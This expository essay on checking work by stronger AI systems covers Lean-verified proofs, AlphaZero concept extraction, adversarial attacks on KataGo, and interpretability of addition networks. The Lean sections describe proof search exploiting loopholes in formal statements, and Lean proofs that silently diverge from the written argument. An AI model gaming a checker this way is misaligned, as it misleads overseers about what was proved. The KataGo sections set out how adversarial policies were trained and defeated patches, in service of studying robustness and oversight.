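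Tymoczko still had a point about programs written for a single proof, which referees have no good way to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, at about 74%. The proof combined some 300 pages of argument with extensive computation. After four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all of it. Hales then started a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could check every logical step, and the project finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, covering both the computer's part and the part done by hand.

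### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Hales and Gonthier used proof assistants, programs that check proofs written in a formal language. AI mathematics in 2026 mostly uses one called Lean. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts.

A Lean proof begins with a formal statement. Suppose we want to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by two rules:

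n + 0 = n

n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

The first rule is that adding 0 on the right changes nothing. It doesn't cover adding 0 on the left, so 0 + n = n needs a proof. The case n = 0 follows from the first rule. For the other cases, suppose that 0 + n = n for some n. By the second rule, 0 + (n + 1) is (0 + n) + 1, which is n + 1 by our supposition. So if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next, and by induction it holds for all of them.

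Lean stores this argument as a proof term, a single expression built from smaller pieces. One piece proves the case n = 0, and another is a function that turns a proof for n into a proof for n + 1. The outermost part of the term applies the rule of induction to these two pieces. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the first piece proves 0 + 0 = 0, that the function returns a proof for n + 1, and that the rule of induction allows the conclusion. If one piece proves something slightly different, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

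A proof of a hard theorem can have millions of pieces, but the kernel checks each of them in the same way. It doesn't need to follow the proof's strategy, because it never has to choose the next step. The proof term also doesn't record whether a person wrote it or an AI model produced it after thousands of failed attempts. So the kernel can oversee a delegate that reasons in a completely different way, as long as the delegate writes its proofs in the kernel's formal language.

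The difference between a language model and the kernel helps catch errors. The model's typical mistake is a step that sounds right but doesn't follow, and the kernel checks only whether the step follows. In Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the computer "way pickier than I am".

Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it is still trusting several things:

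1. The formal statement, together with every definition it uses, says what people meant.
2. The file proves that statement, and not a different one with a similar name.
3. The proof uses only accepted axioms. Lean has three standard ones, but an author can add more. The keyword "sorry" lets Lean accept a step with no proof, and a command called native_decide accepts the output of a compiled program without having the kernel repeat the calculation.
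4. The logic behind Lean is consistent, so that nobody can use it to prove a falsehood.
5. The kernel applies that logic correctly.
6. The computer ran the kernel properly, and no malicious code in the proof's files interfered.

Lean has had bugs. A mathematician working in good faith is unlikely to stumble on a bug in the kernel, but a program that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes could well find one. The usual protection is to run the same proof through kernels that different people have written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. (They could still share a mistake in the description of the logic that they all implement.)

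### When the formal statement is not the intended one

No kernel can help with the first item on the list, because it has no access to what anyone meant. Some traps come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean's designers and the developers of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, chose values for the cases that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined.

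| Expression | Ordinary meaning | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 5, as natural numbers | No natural number (it would be −2) | 0 |
| 1 / 0, as real numbers | Undefined | 0 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + …, as real numbers | No finite sum | 0 |

Ramanujan gave the last of these the value −1/12, using his own definition of such a sum. Lean's subtraction and division agree with the ordinary operations wherever those have a value, but its infinite sum doesn't always agree with the ordinary one. Mathlib's standard definition counts a series as having a sum only if the order of the terms makes no difference. The order does matter for 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, so Lean gives this series the value 0, although its ordinary sum is about 0.693.

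These conventions can change what a statement says. The square root of 2 is irrational, which means that no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y². Someone might formalize this as the claim that no positive natural numbers satisfy

x² − 2y² = 0.

The two claims are equivalent on paper, but the second is false in Lean, because x = 1 and y = 1 give 1 − 2, which is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. An AI model asked to settle the formal claim could answer with this pair of numbers, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof. We can avoid the problem by writing x² = 2y², or by using the integers, where 1 − 2 is −1.

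Everyone knows that the square root of 2 is irrational, so somebody would look for the mistake. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so the same slip could pass for a discovery. A program that searches for any proof the kernel will accept is also likely to find such a loophole, because a proof that exploits it is usually much shorter than a real one. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the software company noze, describes the outcome as "a theorem that is true and off target".

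Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis shows the care this takes. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then s has real part ½. A textbook wouldn't mention s = 1, because ζ has no value there, but in Lean ζ must have a value everywhere. If its value at 1 had been 0 and the statement had not excluded that point, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

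### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that a blow-up can occur. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

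About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem at once. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, they reached the solution after 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. In their construction an outside force pushes the fluid, which Clay's rules allow. Clay said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled", and that it would not rush its review.

The Lean proof differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two line by line in a few places. In one, the written proof claims to control one function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another place, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

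They show how this can happen using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative, although the first is −1 at x = 0. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Lean certifies the theorem, which is true, but the user's argument is still wrong.

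An AI system that revises a proof until Lean accepts it has no reason to preserve the original reasoning, and must depart from that reasoning if it is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code establishes the theorem but make no claim about whether OpenAI's paper is correct. OpenAI responded that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

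This matters to a mathematician who wants to use the bound with m + 4 derivatives in other work, because the certificate doesn't cover that bound. It also matters to anyone reading the paper to learn why the theorem is true, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a blow-up is possible.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is harder, in a technical sense, than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This rules out a method that works for every text. A particular text may still be easy to translate, and a person who knows the field can compare a short theorem with its formal version.

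### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. Some would be among the most important results in modern mathematics. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

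About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and said that some results without a formalization might contain errors. It promised to fix them quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts that had faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

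That makes 17 manuscripts out of 722, or about 2.4%. The true share with errors must be higher unless readers found every mistake in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried about the majority that had no Lean version.

The correctness of the certified results is weak evidence that the others are correct. A proof with a gap is harder to formalize than a sound one, so the manuscripts without Lean versions may contain a disproportionate share of the flawed proofs. Some manuscripts also build on each other. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that a claimed solution to one famous problem, whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results in the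 release that nobody had confirmed. An error in either could invalidate the solution.

Even when a result had a Lean proof, someone had to check that its formal statement matched the original problem. Nobody had confirmed this when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. They were less worried about the result on zeta zeros, because its statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI had also rerun the machine check of that result.

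Many of the papers were almost unreadable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if it had come to him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Two mathematicians had similarly returned Ramanujan's letters without comment. If the letters had included Lean proofs, Hardy would not have had to guess how common brilliant frauds are.

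Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve. By OpenAI's figures, the model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried. This rate doesn't matter for a certified theorem, but someone judging an uncertified proof would like to know how often the model produces convincing arguments that turn out to be wrong, and they can't work that out from the number of problems it solved.

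### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three further results, one of them about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. It kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

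Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admitted in the note that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

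The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers most of what a Lean user has to trust. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same proof, and several kernels accepted it. The kernels checked an exported copy that could not execute any code hidden in the original files, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

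Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. These proofs are reassuring about bugs, but we still have to trust the logic. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that also covers the logic has to assume something beyond that logic.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them. Rubinstein used Claude Code to help run the check, so Anthropic's software was involved in both the proof and its verification. That would be a serious weakness if his were the only check, but he published the scripts, and others had run their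 own checks.

Sutherland tested the formal statement in a different way. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he checked whether he could derive from the new proof some of the many claims known to be true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the statement had not correctly expressed the hypothesis, these derivations would probably have failed.

James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right. He gave that figure within about a week, for a proof too long for anyone to read. The Kepler referees had given almost the same figure after four years of reading. The result also supports OpenAI's October paper on zeta zeros, since the full hypothesis implies that no zeros have real part above 7/8.

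An overseer gets much less from an unfinished certificate. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. A key step needs a file of numerical data, and nobody else can fully check the result until they release it.

Tymoczko had asked for surveyability partly because surveying a proof both convinces a reader that the theorem is true and shows why. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after Alpöge's announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and Maynard said mathematicians wanted to know why it was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari defended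 Alpöge, arguing that work on understanding the hypothesis could now begin.

Rubinstein has begun to explain the argument in the style of ordinary number theory, in a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further claims. It proves none of the thirteen in full, so a reader still has to rely on Lean for them.

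### Research with no certificate

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

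A machine can confirm that an experiment's code runs and reproduces its figures, but whether the experiment answers the question is a matter of judgement. The judges here were unusually well placed because they had already done the research themselves. Nobody has done the research for a new question, and there would be little point in delegating it if an overseer had to do it first to judge the result.

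Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at such work, and the original authors may have favoured approaches like their own. Anyone who doubts these verdicts would have to ask other researchers, who might disagree, whereas a mathematician who doubts a Lean proof can run it through another kernel.

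## Go and chess programs: testing a stronger player and learning from it

The people who judged the AI agents' research had done the same research themselves. Nobody has that advantage in judging the best chess and Go programs, which play better than any person. But the rules determine who won each game, so even a beginner can tell whether the program succeeded.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. Every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly, so whether a move was a mistake has a true answer. But there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to work out that answer for a whole game.

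### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players were conventionally taught not to play. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake (Google DeepMind, 2026). About a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place, and AlphaGo won the game.

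According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had begun by learning from thousands of expert games. The figure is a prediction about people and doesn't measure how good the move is. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching ahead and using a second neural network to estimate who would win.

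In the fourth game Lee played a surprising move, the 78th, and went on to win. Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* reports that the forecast for this move was also one in 10,000. Most moves that experts almost never play are bad, and we remember Lee's move and the program's because the players who made them won.

A win may be only weak evidence that a particular move was good. Suppose that AlphaGo would beat Lee 80% of the time after a good 37th move and 70% of the time after a slightly bad one, since it could outplay him later. The win then multiplies the odds that the move was good by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, which raises a 50% probability to about 53%. The stone's later usefulness adds some evidence, but AlphaGo chose its later moves with the stone already on the board, and a strong player can find a use for stones in many places.

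A better test would be to play on from the same position many times, sometimes with move 37 and sometimes with the move the experts preferred. If the true difference in win rate is two percentage points, each move needs about 5,000 games for that difference to be twice its standard error. Only programs can play so many games at this level, so the test will miss anything that all of those programs miss.

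Even AlphaGo's 4–1 match win is weaker evidence of its strength than it looks, because an evenly matched player would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. ELF OpenGo, a later program, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, which an evenly matched player would do about once in a million attempts. An overseer can therefore establish fairly quickly that a program is stronger than people, but still be unable to tell whether a particular move was good. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), written after the fifth game, left open whether one of AlphaGo's early moves had been a mistake or a creative idea.

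### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

If people can't judge a program's moves with the concepts they have, they could try to learn the concepts it uses. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers can recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given position. AlphaZero learned these concepts without seeing any human games. Schut and colleagues set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

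They first looked for the parts of the network most likely to contain such concepts. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each layer. In two of the late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the grandmasters' games. By the same count, the raw positions from AlphaZero's games were less varied, so the variety of the positions doesn't explain the difference. The number of directions is only a rough measure of the number of concepts, but they used it to decide where to search.

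Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one it had rejected, and looked for a set of weights, v, that told the two apart. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a position a score, and this score had to be higher along the preferred continuation:

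v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

Here z⁺(t) is the set of activations t steps into the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is the set t steps into the rejected one. Many sets of weights can satisfy this condition. The method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most weights at zero. The candidate concept is the direction these weights define in the space of activations.

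Suppose a layer had only three units. After one step, their values are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 2, 3 and 1 in the rejected one. After two steps, they are 3, 6 and 0 in the preferred continuation and 4, 4 and 0 in the rejected one. Putting all the weight on the middle unit passes, because the preferred continuation scores higher at both steps, 5 against 3 and then 6 against 4. Putting it all on the first unit fails, because the two continuations are level at the first step and the preferred one is lower at the second.

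Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the preferred continuation should contain less of the concept, so the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues left out pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected continuations that branch off a few moves later, which makes it harder for a meaningless direction to fit by chance. They acknowledge that the method may miss some concepts, since it can find only those that the network represents as a weighted sum of activations.

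Two filters then removed most of what was useless or already known:

- **Teachability.** They showed example positions to another AI program that lacked the concept. A concept passed if the program then got better at such positions faster. Examples from a random direction produced no improvement.
- **Novelty.** They kept a direction only if it contained information present in the activations from AlphaZero's games and absent from those of human games.

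For each surviving concept, Schut and colleagues looked for chess positions where the best continuation satisfied all of the concept's inequalities. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. They say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They found the concept hard to name without oversimplifying it, and described it roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

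### Teaching the grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four leading grandmasters, including current or former world champions. Because the concepts had no good names, the researchers taught them by example. The grandmasters solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles. Their answers agreed with AlphaZero's more often after the teaching than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

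The evidence that the teaching caused this improvement is weak. The puzzles at the end were different from the ones at the start, so they may have been easier. The study describes no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on similar puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. With so few puzzles, scores can also change a lot by chance. A player who has an even chance of solving each puzzle, and learns nothing, will still solve at least three more in a second set of twelve about 15% of the time.

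An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move, so a higher score shows only that the grandmasters agreed with the program more often. If AlphaZero misjudged some type of position, a grandmaster who learned the same error would also score better, although AlphaZero is so strong that agreeing with it is usually a good sign. An independent engine could have marked the answers, and a second group could have studied examples from random directions.

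Still, the study makes it plausible that experts can pick up part of an unfamiliar reasoning style without a verbal explanation. The result may also mean that the style is less alien than it looks. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break human principles of play. They suspect that people decide too early which ideas are relevant to a position, while AlphaZero starts with fewer expectations about what is relevant.

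### How a weak program beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that was then the strongest available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could also run KataGo's network on any position to help it predict KataGo's replies.

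Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to end the game early by passing, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. They then gave KataGo a rule against passing too soon, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched version, which exposed a completely different flaw.

The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late, and lost the whole ring at once. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

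The adversary beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it was otherwise bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. So Go players can't be ranked in a single order in which each player reliably beats everyone below.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

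In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered this estimate only one move before it lost the ring, too late to serve as a warning. KataGo had learned to make these estimates from games against itself, in which such rings hardly mattered. Estimates that are well calibrated on ordinary games can be wrong almost every time against an opponent who chooses which positions arise.

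If a program wins 1,000 ordinary games in a row, an overseer can be fairly sure that it loses fewer than 3 in 1,000 such games, because at a higher loss rate the chance of 1,000 straight wins would be under 5%. But, as with Hardy's verified formulas, the record can't reveal a flaw that never arises in ordinary cases. KataGo's flaw was rare in normal play only because normal opponents had no reason to steer towards it, and there was no deceptive plan for an overseer to discover.

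### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

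Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. For the first of these two, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against the newest adversary each time. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the usual type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each.

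| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version lost to a new kind of attack. KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, in a position where it would need to capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and this rule blocked the recapture. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as part of its input. The other three attacks in the table all used rings, with variations that look minor to a person and are about equally easy for a person to stop. But training KataGo against one variation gave it little protection against the next.

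The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power behind the nine-round version of KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but in only 4% at 4,096. The nine-round version also beat every earlier adversary from its own training. Tseng and colleagues conclude that stopping a known attack is easy but that an attacker can usually find a new one. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too.

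Nobody has established why the flaw persists. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network uses a local rule to determine whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. The vision transformer had the flaw too, which is evidence against blaming the type of network, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs trained this way.

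### What a weaker overseer can do

Go programs are unusually easy to test by their results, because the rules determine who won each finished game. But playing more ordinary games doesn't test a program against new types of opponent or in new types of position.

Searching for failures covers more, and the KataGo experiments show that the searcher can be much weaker than the delegate. The only feedback Wang and colleagues' adversary needed was whether it had won. It could also play any number of games against a copy that never adapted, as an overseer often can before putting a system to use. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a field with no clear rule for who won, the overseer would first need some other way to recognize a failure.

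An overseer learns less from a failed search for weaknesses than from a successful one. With the passing trick blocked, KataGo looked safe for 1,000 games, until the attacking program trained further and found the ring attack. A failed search does indicate how much effort an attacker would need, at least with that method.

For some local fights in Go, an overseer can have a certificate. In the study of life-and-death problems, solvers prove whether a group will live or die. A proof of survival is a tree that contains a good answer to every attacking move that matters. The solvers keep the tree small by working out which area of the board can affect the result and ignoring moves elsewhere. They solved 83 problems from one collection of full-board positions. A simple program can check such a tree without relying on judgment about any position, but there is no prospect of a certificate for an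 opening move like move 37.

An overseer who learns some of the delegate's concepts may be able to judge moves that once looked like blunders. Professional Go players have tried this on a large scale by training with programs every day. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how far a single move could affect several groups and areas at once. Professionals after 2016 kept more of the board unsettled in this way than earlier professionals, and came close to the level of the program Leela Zero.

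AlphaGo can't have caused the whole change, because the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than professionals. There is also no comparison group of modern professionals who never trained with programs. Players make mistakes steadily more often as unsettled fights accumulate, while the engines Cerioli and colleagues tested seem to keep making few. People may have learned to enter the kinds of position that programs tend to choose without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

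Learning from a delegate's good moves also does little to reveal its bad ones. Many professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw with the rings. These players were consulting KataGo about positions from ordinary games, where its advice was usually excellent.

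## How language models add numbers and what they say they did

Nobody has established why KataGo misjudges large rings of stones, partly because nobody can work out its method from its network. Researchers have done so for some much smaller networks. The best-known example is a network that adds two numbers, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

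The network adds modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. It quickly memorized the training sums but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right, so it must have found a general method.

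### Adding on a clock

The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which for 10 are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 are 0 and 1. It then combines them by two rules that schools teach in trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

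Here these come to 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score. For a sum of a and b modulo p, the score is

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over a few values of k, called frequencies. The frequency is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. With k = 1 each hour on the clock is 30°, and with k = 5 it is 150°. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is as high as it can be.

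These are the scores for 10 + 3 on the clock.

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but 12 and 2 then score almost as well as the right answer, 1. A second frequency puts the right answer well ahead. Modulo 113, the lead from a single frequency is much smaller, only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

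### Testing the explanation

A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs sharply increased the network's error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise.

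They also looked at the 512 units in the network's middle layer. The explanation implies that only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, matter in the activity of these units. When they removed those ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

Some of the network remains unexplained. A simple formula with a single frequency accounts well for 433 of the 512 units. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged, but the other 79 units were still operating as before.

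Reading the network also showed that the clock method grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the error on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorized. Until then, an overseer who watched only test results would have thought nothing was happening. But Nanda and colleagues tracked the method using frequencies they had read off the finished network, and they say they can't predict when such a jump will come.

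A computer can check all 12,769 of the network's answers in an instant, so an overseer can trust them without knowing any of this. Ordinary addition has too many sums to check them all, but studying a network's method can reveal errors that testing would probably miss. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small five-digit addition network that Quirke and Barez had analysed. The network fails on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carried 1 sets off another carry in every remaining column. A carry through the whole number occurs in about one in 22,000 random sums, so an overseer who tried a thousand sums would probably not see such a carry.

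### Other networks, other methods

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some networks learned the clock method, but others learned a different one, especially when Zhong and colleagues disabled the part of the network that makes it easy to multiply two inputs.

The second method also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, measured clockwise from 12. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 8 and 5 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°, which doubles to 390° and is also 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which is like finding which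 slice of a pizza the midpoint falls in.

Unlike the clock method, this method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, so the method can't distinguish the two pairs, although the first should give 2 and the second 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. One such network got 32.8% of answers right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

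So two networks can learn to do the same sums correctly and still have different weak points. An overseer who studied one and assumed the other worked the same way would look for the other's mistakes in the wrong place.

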